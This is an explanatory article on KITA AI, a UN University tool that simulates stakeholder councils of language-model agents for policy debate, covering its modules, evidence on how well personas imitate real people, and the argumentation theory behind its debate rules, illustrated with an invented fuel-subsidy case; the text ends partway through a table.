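# KITA AI, the UN University's tool for simulated policy debate

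## What KITA AI is, who built it and how it runs

KITA AI is a software tool that simulates debates about public policy. A user enters a policy question, and the tool assembles a council of AI agents to represent the groups the policy would affect. The agents make proposals and object to each other's, and the tool then reports where they disagree, why, and the trade-offs of each position. The United Nations University (UNU) presented it in the autumn of 2026. UNU's institute in Macau developed it with the University of Pretoria in South Africa and AI Singapore, Singapore's national AI programme.

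UNU is mainly a research organisation. United Nations (2025) describes it as a network of institutes that supplies evidence for policy decisions, with research on peace and security, social and economic development, and the environment. The Macau institute, formally the International Institute for Software Technology, works on digital technologies for sustainable development, according to its United Nations University homepage. It had written about AI agents before KITA AI appeared. In July 2026 United Nations University published a report from the institute on "agent harnesses", the software around a model that controls what an agent can do while it runs. Georgina Curto, one of KITA AI's developers, leads a research team in Macau. She has argued in United Nations University's *Africa Leading the Global Effort for AI that Works for All* that locally driven AI communities in Africa produce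 systems better suited to their context.

The name comes from *kita*, the Indonesian word for a "we" that includes the person spoken to, as opposed to *kami*, which excludes them. The United Nations University's project page, *KITA AI*, bases the design principle "For All, With All" on this word, meaning that the tool should keep minority and vulnerable voices from being lost in a majority view. The developers similarly argue that earlier decision-support software, though it increasingly takes account of different human values, still tends to give the user a single consensus recommendation.

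On the same page, United Nations University calls KITA AI the first launch in a "Frontier Agentic Ecosystem for the SDGs" and says the tool is for UN member states and the general public. The exact launch date is unclear. The institute's homepage did not list KITA AI on 19 September 2026. The developers' account of the design dates from 28 September, and the project page was online by 8 October. By late November, when the institute posted *Four Youth Teams Recognised at the AI for SDGs*, the site menu had a link to KITA AI.

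### The basic terms and an example

A language model, or LLM, is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and writes replies to written instructions. In everyday use, an agent is an AI system that acts for somebody. The News International's *UN agency launches group to make AI agents trustworthy* (2026) mentions scheduling, purchasing and running business workflows. KITA AI uses the word more narrowly, for a language model that has a role and a task and runs as one participant in a larger process. These agents produce arguments and do not make purchases or bookings.

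The role comes from a persona, a written description of a stakeholder's demographic traits and values. A persona might describe a 34-year-old motorcycle-taxi driver in a provincial town who has two children and strongly believes that people who work should be able to live on what they earn. The model uses this description to write what such a person might say, without input from a real driver.

The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) are 17 goals for 2030 that UN member states adopted in 2015. They include ending poverty, clean and affordable energy, economic growth and action on climate change. They are part of the 2030 Agenda, which United Nations University's *SDG partnerships* describes as a shared call to all countries to ensure that nobody is left behind. Each goal has targets with indicators, which makes the goals attractive to the designers of a tool meant to measure trade-offs.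 The goals can also conflict, as in the following case.

A government plans to end a fuel subsidy and spend the savings on cash transfers to poor households. (The case is invented for illustration, here and wherever it returns, and none of it is output from KITA AI.) Six parties have a stake in the plan:

- a motorcycle-taxi driver, who buys petrol every working day;
- a smallholder, who needs fuel to pump water and to get crops to market;
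- a salaried commuter, who earns too much to qualify for a transfer;
- a poor household that is missing from the welfare register;
- a finance official, who has to pay for the subsidy out of a tight budget;
- a climate group, which wants the country to burn less fuel.

Their interests are connected. Suppose the driver uses five litres a day on 25 days a month, and the subsidy is worth 20 cents a litre. Ending it costs the driver $25 a month. A transfer of $15, if the driver qualifies for one, leaves a gap of $10. The driver can close the gap by raising fares, but then the commuter pays more, and so does the unregistered household, which receives no transfer. The finance official and the climate group may both want to end the subsidy but disagree about what to do with the money.

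### One question through five modules

KITA AI works in five stages, called modules, each with a set kind of input and output. The Agent Builder, Debate Engine and Report Engine are required, while the Contextualizer and Simulator are optional.

The Contextualizer, which runs first if the user turns it on, searches the web for local data and sources to inform the personas. For the fuel plan, it might look for the pump price, the yearly cost of the subsidy and the share of poor families on the welfare register. Without it, the agents have only the user's text and what the underlying model learned in training, which may be out of date, or limited for a small country.

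A web search does not fully solve that problem, because it can return only what somebody has put online. A finance ministry usually publishes the cost of a subsidy, but the number of families missing from the welfare register is much harder to find, since a count would often start from that same register. Local context is a weak point across this field. Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles (2026), in *Whose Good, Whose Place?*, surveyed 112 papers on agentic AI for social good and found that vagueness about context was concentrated in some settings. They note that many such systems invoke the SDGs as a language of global benefit, but that invoking social good does not make a system accountable to the communities it claims to serve. This makes KITA AI's Contextualizer more important than its optional status suggests, at least where the model's own knowledge is poor.

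Next, the Agent Builder selects the council's members and constructs their personas. In the fuel case, it would have to infer from a sentence or two about subsidies and transfers that a household outside the welfare register has a stake. That is harder than inferring that the taxi driver has one, because almost any discussion of petrol prices would bring taxi drivers to mind.

The Debate Engine then runs the debate, in which agents make formal proposals, question each other's reasoning, cite sources and raise objections based on the values in their personas. The driver's agent might propose a two-year phase-out, and the finance official's agent might answer that two more years of subsidy would use up the money meant for the transfers. The engine keeps a map of these arguments and objections. A debate can end without agreement, and KITA AI treats that as a result to report.

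The user can add the Simulator, which models a policy's effects, between the debate and the report. In this example, it could estimate how much bus and taxi fares would rise after the subsidy ended, which the agents might not settle by debating.

Last, the Report Engine evaluates the proposals through several value-system lenses. A lens is a set of criteria for judging a proposal, such as the SDGs or an ethical tradition with roots in the region concerned. The engine applies the lenses side by side, so the phase-out could do well on protecting incomes and badly on emissions in the same report. The output goes to a human policymaker, who decides. United Nations University therefore calls the tool a deliberation-support system and explicitly rules out a role for it as an automated decision-maker.

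### The transcript, the plugins and the choice of model

The modules communicate through a shared transcript that every module reads and adds to. The Contextualizer's sources go in first, followed by the personas, the arguments and the evaluation. The institute says the discussion is entirely transparent. In practice, this means a reader who doubts a line in the final report can look in the transcript for the argument behind it and any source an agent cited.

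That transparency is limited, because the transcript preserves what the agents wrote, and a language model's written reasons may not match the computation that produced its answer. Errors in one module can also affect the later ones. If the Contextualizer picks up a pump price from before the last devaluation, the Agent Builder may write personas around it, the agents may argue from it, and the Report Engine may score proposals that depend on it. An attentive user can catch the error in the transcript, but the later modules have no independent information to check it against.

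Each module carries out its stage through an interchangeable plugin. A developer could give the Debate Engine a new plugin with different rules of argument and leave the Agent Builder and the Report Engine unchanged. This helps researchers test whether the rules of debate change the outcome, because they can change the rules while keeping the same council.

KITA AI sends its requests through OpenRouter, a commercial service that gives one program access to language models from many companies, so an operator can replace one model with another without rebuilding the tool. Models differ in price, in how well they handle different languages and in how well they handle questions about a given country, so the best model for a debate about Indonesian fuel prices may not be the best for one about South African housing. The operator can also switch models if a company withdraws the one in use.

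This flexibility makes KITA AI harder to evaluate as a whole. Two runs of the fuel question could differ because the operator changed the model, the web search returned different pages, or the language model's answers varied between runs. Any measurement of the tool's performance would apply only to the plugins and model used. Although United Nations University describes the agents as independent, several can run on the same model. Six personas would then share the same training data and any gaps in it, even if they disagreed sharply.

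Routing also affects confidentiality. A request sent through OpenRouter leaves the user's computers for an outside service, which passes it to a model provider. This hardly matters for a policy already under public discussion, but a ministry that has not yet announced the end of a fuel subsidy has more reason to worry, since a leak could lead drivers to rush to fill up at the old price.

Users enter a scenario through an interface, where they can follow the discussion and see which sources the agents used. They can change the inputs at any time. For example, an official who notices that nobody on the council represents unregistered households could add those households to the scenario and run the debate again. Users can also backtest the tool by running it on a past policy debate to see whether it reproduces the known outcome.

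### How it differs from a chatbot

The UN released another AI tool at almost the same time. According to the United Nations' *New SDG Chat launched to empower global engagement on sustainable development* (2026), published on 1 October, SDG Chat answers typed questions about the Sustainable Development Goals in the six official UN languages. It draws on more than 800 UN publications and the websites of the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs. The department built it with the UN's technology office and the consulting firm Accenture. It presents the tool as an introduction to its publications and encourages users to read the originals.

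SDG Chat would answer a question about ending fuel subsidies using what the department has published. KITA AI would respond with a set of competing positions, some of which nobody may ever have written down. The difference affects what a user can check. A user can check a chatbot's summary of a UN report against the report itself. When a KITA AI agent speaking for the taxi driver rejects a one-off payment, the user can check the petrol price it cites, but no document settles whether drivers would reject the payment, so somebody would have to ask them.

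SDG Chat has a more modest task than KITA AI, and its answers are much easier to verify. KITA AI is better suited to a minister who already has the reports and wants to know who will object to a plan.

### What is publicly known about its use

Very little is known about KITA AI in practice. Web and news searches found no public code, named users, government trials, independent coverage or launch event. Search indexes can lag by months, so the searches could easily have missed a trial or code release in the autumn of 2026. United Nations University's *UNU Macau AI Conference 2026*, an overview of the institute's main AI gathering of the season, does not mention KITA AI. But the conference, held on 25 and 26 November, was about education, so a policy-debate tool would have been an odd fit.

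The missing code is the most serious of these gaps for anyone assessing the tool from outside. The default plugins and the instructions that turn a persona into an agent both shape a council's output, and a description of the architecture does not reveal them. With the code, a researcher could run the fuel question fifty times and count how often the council includes the unregistered household.

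## Simulated stakeholders: who gets a seat and how well they are played

A simulated council can misrepresent the public by leaving out a group that the policy would affect, or by giving that group an agent that argues as no member would. In the fuel case, the council might have no agent for the poor household missing from the welfare register. Or it might have one that asks for an information campaign when the household's problem is a lost birth certificate. Adding agents would fix the omission, but fixing the irrelevant request would require a more realistic agent.

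### How the Agent Builder fills the seats

The developers' plugin for the Agent Builder uses a language model to propose the demographic axes that matter for the question, such as income, occupation, region and age. The model also proposes a value system, meaning an explicit ethical framework, to anchor each persona. For example, one persona might judge policies by their total effect on welfare, and another by their effect on the worst off. The user can instead supply the axes and value systems.

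United Nations University and its partners consider this pairing of a demographic identity with an ethical framework one of the features that set KITA AI apart. The pairing can show disagreement within a group. Two taxi drivers on the same income can disagree about the fuel plan because one puts fairness to the poor ahead of the trade's earnings, and a persona made only of demographic traits would hide that. However, the model may assign a group a philosophy that few of its members hold.

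The number of possible personas grows quickly. Suppose that the model proposes four axes with three values each, and that there are five value systems to choose from. (These figures are an illustration, not KITA AI's settings.) The number of different personas is then

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 405.

A council of six covers 1.5% of the 405 possible personas, and there are about 5.9 trillion ways to pick the six. The percentage overstates the problem, because many of the 405 would make the same points. Six well-chosen personas can include every value of every axis and all five value systems, but they can cover at most 60 of the 114 possible pairs of traits, counting the value system as a trait. Pairs matter because hardship often comes from a combination, such as being poor and missing from the welfare register.

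The choice of axes matters more than the number of seats. If the model proposes income, occupation, region and age as the axes, none of the 405 personas will include registration status, so even a council of all 405 would have no agent to represent the household.

United Nations University and its partners warn that later stages cannot recover a missing perspective. Those stages work only with the agents already chosen for the council. One of these agents might mention the household. The finance official's agent, for example, could do so when discussing gaps in the register. But no agent would be responsible for pressing the point after another had dismissed it.

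The developers' minimum standard is that the council should include the prominent conflicting voices in a dispute. Taxi drivers easily qualify because they can block a road. But the standard doesn't require including a family that no ministry has on file, because the family isn't prominent and nobody knows whether it is in conflict with anyone. The standard therefore falls short of the promise on the project page to protect vulnerable and minority voices.

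Letting users name the axes helps only if they know about the gap. An official who works from the welfare register every day is unlikely to notice who is missing from it, while a charity that runs a food bank might name the missing household at once.

### Affected interests or discourses

Political theorists disagree about who, or what, a fair discussion has to include. According to the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray's *The All-Affected Principle* traces the idea to a maxim in the Codex of Justinian, a collection of Roman law, and notes that many credit its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion available, but he also found it awkward. It could require a different electorate for every decision, and it could give Latin Americans a vote in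 US elections because US policy has large effects in Latin America.

The philosopher Robert Goodin accepts the awkward result and goes further. *Democratically Binding* (Goodin, 2011) restates a version he first defended in 2007, which includes everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. In practice that means nearly everyone in the world on nearly every question.

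The Agent Builder starts from something much narrower, because the user's scenario already fixes the agenda. In the fuel case, that means ending the subsidy and paying cash transfers. The government could also spend the savings on rural clinics, so villagers without a clinic have a stake in the decision. A model given a paragraph about petrol and cash is unlikely to suggest these villagers as stakeholders.

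Goodin's generous view of whom to include depends on the decision being made by vote. He argues that people with no stake in a question will vote more or less at random, so including them does not change the outcome. This argument does not apply to a debate among six agents, because an agent with no stake still writes proposals and objections and takes a seat that another group needed.

His remarks on guardians fit KITA AI better. The principle protects interests, and people normally speak for themselves because they know their own interests best. When they can't, as with young children, a guardian speaks for them. A good guardian must know the person's interests and be willing to act on them, which is why the role usually goes to family or close friends. An agent's instructions to argue for its persona may substitute for that willingness. The agent's knowledge is the weak point because it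 comes from text, and few texts are by or about a family that the state has never registered.

Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008), in *Discursive Representation*, propose representing discourses as well as persons. A discourse is a shared way of understanding an issue, including who can act, what motives people have and which metaphors fit. In a fuel debate, one discourse might treat cheap petrol as the citizen's share of the nation's oil, and another might treat it as a gift to car owners. They argue that good decisions require every relevant discourse to be represented, but do not require representation in proportion to each discourse's following. Proportionality can even do harm, because a group that leans one way tends to move further in that direction as it talks. They also see a use for a position that nobody holds, like that of the Catholic Church's devil's advocate.

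Q methodology is one technique for finding the discourses. Researchers collect statements about an issue from sources such as discussion groups, speeches and letters to newspapers. They choose 35 to 60 of these and ask people to sort them from "most agree" to "most disagree". A statistical procedure then reduces the sortings to a few discourses and scores how close each person is to each one.

A study of Russia in the late 1990s found three discourses this way. One rejected both the Soviet Union and the post-communist present, and looked to a disciplined autocracy for economic growth. The two people who fitted it best were a student who described herself as a nonpartisan atheist and a construction worker who claimed not to care about politics. No obvious demographic category would have grouped them together. Dryzek and Niemeyer therefore warn that a wide range of social characteristics does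 not guarantee a wide range of discourses.

KITA AI borrows from both theories but fully applies neither. The demographic axes fit the all-affected principle, as does the promise on the United Nations University page of a council "representing relevant demographics, economic interests, and civic perspectives". The value systems, the standard of prominent conflicting voices, and the lack of any rule that seats should match population shares are closer to discourse representation. But an ethical tradition such as utilitarianism is not a discourse, because it has no position on whether the oil belongs to the nation. On balance, the tool is closer to the theory of Dryzek and Niemeyer, which can justify a council of six. Their methods, however, find the discourses by studying what people say and think, whereas the Agent Builder relies by default on a language model's guesses.

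### What kind of stand-in a persona is

A persona has less authority than a survey respondent or a statistical sample, though it is easily mistaken for one. A survey respondent is a real person who can surprise the researcher, for instance by saying that police fines worry her more than petrol. For a statistical sample, a pollster selects such people with known probabilities and can therefore calculate how far the result may be from the whole population's view. Synthetic persona data involve neither a sampling process nor a real response process, as *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) points out. If four of six agents oppose the fuel plan, the user cannot infer what share of the country opposes it.

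A spokesperson, such as the chair of a drivers' association, is chosen by the members, can make a deal for them, and can lose the job over a bad one. The taxi driver agent has no such mandate, so if it accepts a two-year phase-out in the debate, that doesn't commit any real drivers.

Each persona is a prediction of how a certain kind of person would argue. Since 2023, researchers have tested many such predictions, mostly by comparing simulated survey answers with real ones. None of these tests used KITA AI, and its developers have published no accuracy figures for its personas.

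### How well language models imitate people

Argyle and colleagues established the approach in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They gave the language model GPT-3 short backgrounds of real participants in a US election survey and had it answer as those people. They called this silicon sampling. For votes in three presidential elections, the simulated answers correlated with the real ones at 0.90 to 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match, according to the research review *AI-generated survey data*. This was a favourable test because American party loyalties predict votes well and much online text discusses which Americans vote for whom.

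Results on other questions were worse. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which simulated respondents overstated the hostility between American parties and racial groups about sevenfold. It also reports that models do worst on socially sensitive topics, where they tend towards respectable answers. This is a problem for a tool meant to warn ministers. If many salaried commuters resent paying higher fares to fund transfers for other people, a model that softens this into a polite concern about fairness would hide the resentment that might defeat the plan.

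Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, explain why models would caricature groups. Online text rarely identifies its author. Sighted people may well have written a text that mentions blind people, for example, so a model trained on such text tends to reproduce what outsiders think of the group. Training also rewards a model for producing the most probable text, which favours a group's typical answer over the range of answers its members give.

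To test this, they recruited 3,200 people in the United States and compared their written answers with those of four models from 2023, across 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants wrote as members of a group, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. The researchers then measured whether the models' answers were closer to the members' answers or to the imitations. On the question of what it is like to have a given identity, the models' answers for visually impaired people were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of 24 comparisons. The same was true for white people in 23 of 24, so the fault is not limited to marginalised groups. When the researchers asked for a visually impaired person's thoughts on immigration, GPT-4 wrote about not being able to see the crowds at the border.

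The models' answers were also less varied than people's for nearly every group and measure. Across a hundred answers, GPT-4 tended to use only three of five possible positions. When the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, GPT-4's answers became nonsensical before they became as varied as people's.

Those models are now old. The best recent evidence comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), since revised using Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. An AI interviewed 1,052 US adults by voice for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants then completed surveys, economic games and five experiments, and did so again two weeks later. People are not fully consistent, so a fair test compares a simulation's accuracy with how well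 people match their own earlier answers.

The original version became known for its finding that agents built from the interviews reproduced participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which simulates how Canadians would judge their government's AI strategy, cites this figure. The revised results show what such a figure includes.

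| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| A paragraph that participants wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Demographic traits | 60.4% |
| The two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| The interview plus other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participants' own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

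Predictions based on demographic traits did about one percentage point better than a rule that gives everyone the most common answer. That rule would score about 75% on the scale that produced the famous 85%, because many survey questions have one popular answer. Tests of KITA AI's personas should therefore include a simple baseline. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) uses a demanding one, predicting each answer from how real people with the same demographic traits answered.

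The demographic profile is also the study condition most like a KITA AI persona. KITA AI adds an ethical framework, but because a model picks it, this adds no new facts about real people.

Park and colleagues also found that the demographic simulations' answers agreed with those of a simulation of no particular person 75% of the time, but with those of the person they were meant to portray only 61% of the time. The simulated answers varied only 70% as much as the real ones. Simulated attitudes also followed ideology too closely, with an average correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.26 among the participants. In a debate, this could produce a smallholder who is conservative on every issue, when a real one might want lower taxes, a bigger subsidy and a new state school.

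Interviews reduced most of these distortions, and they did not need to be long. When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, leaving the equivalent of 24 minutes of talk, accuracy was still 67.1%, and about three-quarters of the gain over demographic traits remained. A ministry could probably improve its personas more by interviewing some drivers, farmers and unregistered families for half an hour each than by adding axes.

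The economic games were an exception. Simulated players came closer than people did to the choices that earn the most money, and interviews did not correct this. A simulated driver might accept a compensation offer because it makes financial sense, when a real driver would refuse because the last government broke a similar promise. Newer models do not always do better. The older GPT-4o showed little of the loss of variety seen with Claude Opus 5.5, so an operator who switches KITA AI to another model cannot assume that the personas have improved.

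In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a Pew Research Center report, Smith (2026) similarly found that digital twins, which are AI copies of individual people, estimated the public mood poorly. The errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In a companion report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), Smith adds that synthetic respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. Agents in a debate tool may therefore disagree neatly along group lines even where members of the real groups disagree among themselves.

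Familiar questions seem to be easier for AI to answer as people would. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, tested several methods for Verasight, a survey company with a commercial interest in the answer. One method came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but it missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Questions about a fuel reform in a country with few polls would be among the harder ones.

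### Personas drawn from a survey

Developers can put more real information into a persona without interviewing anyone. *Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library of the same name for simulated deliberation. The library can select a real participant from the American National Election Studies, a survey of the US public, and turn that person's traits and political views into a persona. It selects participants according to the survey's weights, so a large set of personas has roughly the same make-up as the US population.

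These personas gave more varied answers than personas with only a political label in at least 95% of comparisons. Ashkinaze and colleagues also ran three experiments in which simulated focus groups drafted material for a particular audience, such as proposals for a homeless shelter that would appeal to liberals. Real members of the audience preferred the focus group's version to a single model's in 75% of trials. This is useful evidence that simulated discussion can improve a draft, but weaker evidence that the agents argued as real liberals or conservatives would, because the participants judged only the finished text.

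Weighted selection can leave minority groups out of a small council. A group that makes up 5% of the population has only a 26% chance of getting at least one of six seats, and the council would need 59 seats to raise that chance to 95%. Dryzek and Niemeyer object to random selection on the same grounds. KITA AI avoids this problem by choosing stakeholders deliberately. It might work best to choose the groups this way and then take each persona's details from a real survey participant from that group. That requires a good survey, and a household that the welfare office has never found may be missing from the survey too.

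### Countries and languages with less data

Most of this evidence comes from the United States, while KITA AI is for all UN member states. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) reports that existing evaluations overwhelmingly use English-language surveys of rich Western populations, and instead tests the method in a Mandarin-speaking democracy. Park and colleagues note that their interviews and surveys were all in English.

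Tests from elsewhere are not encouraging. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) based its conclusion on data from the European Social Survey. A persona from a given country may therefore express a general idea of that country, whatever the rest of its description. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found the problem named in its title with a survey in Lithuanian. Survey researchers already struggle to compare answers across languages, and using a model that learned mainly from English to answer in Lithuanian adds a second translation problem.

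There has been little work on simulated opinion in Singapore, home of one of KITA AI's developers. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) describes an earlier test there in which accuracy was much lower for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44. High average accuracy for a country can therefore hide poor accuracy for a minority, the kind of group KITA AI is meant to protect.

Lithuania and Singapore are both prosperous, and evidence from poorer countries is even scarcer. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions* cites a study that simulated the well-being of 64,000 people in 64 countries and reported errors in its estimates. But that study was about life satisfaction, and a debate about fuel requires much more local knowledge.

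The UN's own experts have also raised the language problem. The UN Innovation Network's notice *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises a November 2026 brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The panel found substantial performance gaps in many underrepresented languages and concluded that systems that do well in English may not serve all populations equally. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* reports the panel's earlier observation that people speak more than 7,000 languages and AI models support only a small fraction of them.

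This affects KITA AI in two ways. A user who writes in a poorly supported language may get a worse debate. And if a community mostly speaks such a language, or passes on its views by word of mouth, a model has less text for learning to imitate its members, even when the whole debate is in English. Describing the smallholder persona as a speaker of a minority language doesn't add any information about what speakers of that language think.

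The developers are well placed to know this. IDRC, a Canadian development agency that helps fund the work, lists one of KITA AI's authors, Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, as a member of the panel. Marivate leads a laboratory for African languages. The panel recommends evaluation sets that native speakers help develop. A similar exercise would suit KITA AI, in which speakers of a language could read what an agent wrote on behalf of people like them and mark what sounds false.

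### Whether it is enough to raise the right argument

Defenders of simulated stakeholders can reply that most of these tests measure the wrong thing. A minister uses a council to learn which objections a plan will meet, so a persona only has to raise the right argument. It need not predict how a particular driver would fill in a questionnaire. Wang and colleagues, who are otherwise critical, agree that using personas to widen a range of answers is easier to justify than using them to replace people.

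Their experiment on this use supports the reply but casts doubt on the Agent Builder's reliance on demographic axes. They gave models open questions, such as what to think of chatbots in therapy, and measured how many different answers each kind of persona produced. Every model reached its widest range of answers without personas based on race, gender, age or disability. Random character sketches did best on most models, and star signs and personality types did well on the remaining one. If the aim is only to collect arguments, adding a random biography may help more than adding another demographic axis.

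The unregistered household is a good test of the reply. The household's most basic argument is that it will pay higher fares and receive no transfer. Economists have written for decades about poor families whom welfare programmes miss, so a capable model can produce this argument without knowing anything about the family. The council does need an agent for the household, or at least one told to ask who gets nothing. If it has one, the reply succeeds, because a minister who had overlooked the gap now knows about it, and it does not matter that the warning came from a simulation.

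The council then has to discuss a remedy, and the right one depends on why the family is not on the register. The parents may have no birth certificates. They may live in a settlement that the city does not recognise, or two bus rides from the welfare office, or they may have applied and never heard back. A mobile registration van would help a family that lives too far away, but not one without papers. A model can list these reasons, but it cannot identify which is common in a given district unless somebody has published that information.

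Poor imitation begins to matter here. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* describes a Korean study that simulated participants in in-depth interviews and reproduced their opinions in part, but not their personal experiences. How a family came to be missing from the register is a personal experience, and it is unlikely to be in the training data because, as Wang and colleagues point out, 37% of the world's population has never used the internet.

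A plausible but wrong argument can do harm in a debate. Suppose the household's agent asks for a registration van and the finance official's agent agrees to pay for one. The report would then show that the council had raised and settled an objection, and the minister would have less reason to look further. It would be safer to use the council's warning about the gap, and to ask a social worker in the district why the families are not on the register.

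## How the agents argue and when a proposal survives

The rules of KITA AI's Debate Engine determine whether an objection counts as settled. The engine records the debate as an argument graph, a map of which arguments attack which others. According to United Nations University, the engine is meant to make disagreement explicit, resolve it where possible and otherwise describe it.

The default plugin combines three older ideas. Agents write each proposal in a form that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin devised in 1958. They debate it under the rules of a dialogue game, a kind of system the computer scientist Henry Prakken reviewed in 2006. The plugin then uses the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung's 1995 theory of argument to determine which proposals survive.

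### Toulmin's parts of an argument

Toulmin thought formal logic was a poor guide to how people assess arguments in everyday life. Hitchcock and Verheij (2006), in their *Introduction* to a collection of essays on his model, describe how an argument grows as a challenger asks questions. The speaker makes a claim. If the challenger asks what the claim rests on, the speaker gives data, meaning the relevant facts. If the challenger asks how those facts lead to the claim, the speaker states a warrant, a general rule that permits the step. Many warrants have exceptions, so the speaker may add a qualifier such as "presumably" and a rebuttal that names the exceptions. If the challenger doubts the warrant, the speaker offers backing, such as a statute or census statistics.

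The fuel plan could take this form:

- **Claim:** the government should end the fuel subsidy and pay cash transfers to poor households.
- **Data:** better-off households buy most of the petrol, so they receive most of the subsidy.
- **Warrant:** money meant to protect living standards should go to the people with the least.
- **Backing:** the country's social protection law sets this priority.
- **Qualifier:** presumably.
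- **Rebuttal:** unless poor people lose income before the transfers reach them.

An agent that disagrees can now object to a particular part of the argument. One agent might dispute the figures on who buys petrol. Another, whose persona regards cheap petrol as the citizen's share of the nation's oil, could accept the figures but reject the warrant. These two objections can look alike in ordinary prose, but better statistics would answer only the first.

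The parts of an argument can be hard to tell apart. Hitchcock and Verheij mention that one contributor, James Klumpp, found that students of speech communication have great difficulty distinguishing data from warrants. A language model could make the same mistake and present a contestable value judgement as a fact.

Toulmin also held that standards of argument vary by field. For example, a budget forecast is normal backing in a finance ministry, while a taxi driver might offer a week's takings. Thomas Goodnight proposed that speakers in complex controversies should also justify their choice of field. KITA AI's published design does not include this step, so the agents could adopt the ministry's standards of evidence without any of them defending those standards.

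### Debate as a game with rules

*Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) describes a persuasion dialogue as a game. The players can make moves such as claiming something, asking why, giving reasons, conceding and retracting. A protocol determines which moves are legal at each point, and other rules determine what each move commits the speaker to and who wins.

In the running example, Paul claims that his car is safe because it has an airbag. Olga agrees that it has an airbag but denies that it is safe, because newspapers have reported airbags going off without cause. Paul answers that newspapers are unreliable on technical matters. Olga's argument is a rebutting attack, because it supports the opposite conclusion. Paul's reply is an undercutting attack, because it challenges whether Olga's reason supports her conclusion, without showing that the car is safe.

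According to United Nations University, an objection in KITA AI's version of the game must quote the argument it targets, and an objection that nobody answers counts as conceded.

The quotation shows which argument the objection is meant to attack, so software can link the two and a reader can check the link. It does not guarantee relevance, because an agent can quote a sentence about transfers and then object to road tax. Prakken's framework includes a stricter test that a protocol can impose, under which a move is relevant only if defeating its target would make the speaker the current winner.

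The rule on unanswered objections resembles the principle that silence implies consent, which is part of a system the philosopher Jim Mackenzie published in 1979. In Mackenzie's game, a player who hears a claim becomes committed to it unless they challenge it. Prakken calls these commitment rules nonstandard. In Prakken's own framework, an unanswered attack also stands for the time being, but players can postpone a reply, and conceding is a separate move.

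Silence is weaker evidence of consent when the players are language models. An agent may fail to answer because the debate has ended, or because the model missed one of five objections in a long transcript. Prakken's framework has two parties, so it is clear who should reply, but a KITA AI council can have six or more, and the published design does not specify which of them must defend a proposal. The fuel plan could lose by default because the finance official's agent used its turn to argue with the climate group.

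The opposite problem is an agent that never stops arguing. Prakken notes that players in his framework can avoid losing by challenging one premise after another. He suggests starting with a body of facts that nobody may dispute, or letting a third party shift the burden of proof to the challenger. KITA AI's Contextualizer could supply those facts, but the agents could then not challenge its errors.

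Persuasion may also not be the right game. Prakken's review follows a classification by the philosopher Douglas Walton, in which persuasion resolves a difference of opinion, deliberation leads to a decision on what to do, and negotiation settles a conflict of interest through a deal. Prakken points out that deliberation can turn into persuasion when people disagree about a plan's likely effects. Persuasion therefore fits a dispute over whether transfers will arrive on time, but it fits less well when the transfer is smaller than the driver's loss. In that case the driver has made no mistake that an argument could correct, and a larger transfer would help.

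### Attack, defence and the grounded extension

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, builds a theory on the saying that the one who has the last word laughs best. He represents a debate as a set of arguments and a relation called attack, which holds between certain pairs of them. He calculates which arguments survive from the attacks alone, regardless of the content of the arguments. An agent can use Toulmin's six parts to choose a target, and a reader can use them to judge the attack, but they do not affect Dung's calculation.

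The calculation uses the idea of defence. A set of arguments defends an argument X if, for every argument that attacks X, some member of the set attacks the attacker. Even the empty set defends an argument that has no attackers. Dung calls a set admissible if none of its members attack each other and the set defends all of them.

Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that a set S defends. The grounded extension is the smallest set for which F(S) = S. In a finite debate, anyone can compute it as follows:

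1. Start with the empty set.
2. Find every argument that the current set defends. On the first pass, these are the arguments that nothing attacks.
3. Make these arguments the new set and repeat step 2.
4. Stop when the set no longer changes.

The grounded extension is a cautious choice because it includes an argument only if a chain of defence leads back to one that nobody has attacked.

### The fuel debate as a graph

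Suppose the debate about the fuel plan contains these arguments:

- **P**, the proposal: end the subsidy and pay transfers.
- **A**, from the taxi driver: income will fall before the transfers arrive. A attacks P.
- **B**, from the finance official: the ministry will pay the first transfer a month early. B attacks A.
- **C**, from the unregistered household: many drivers are not on the register, so an early payment will not reach them. C attacks B.

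Without C, nothing attacks B, so B enters the set first. B attacks A, the only argument against P, so P enters next and the proposal survives. With C in the debate, C enters first and defends A by attacking B. Nothing in the set attacks A, so P stays out and the proposal does not survive.

The official can then add **D**: registration will open before the subsidy ends. D attacks C, which restores B, which in turn defends P.

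| Arguments in the debate | First pass | Second pass | Third pass | Result for P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, A, B | B | B, P | no change | survives |
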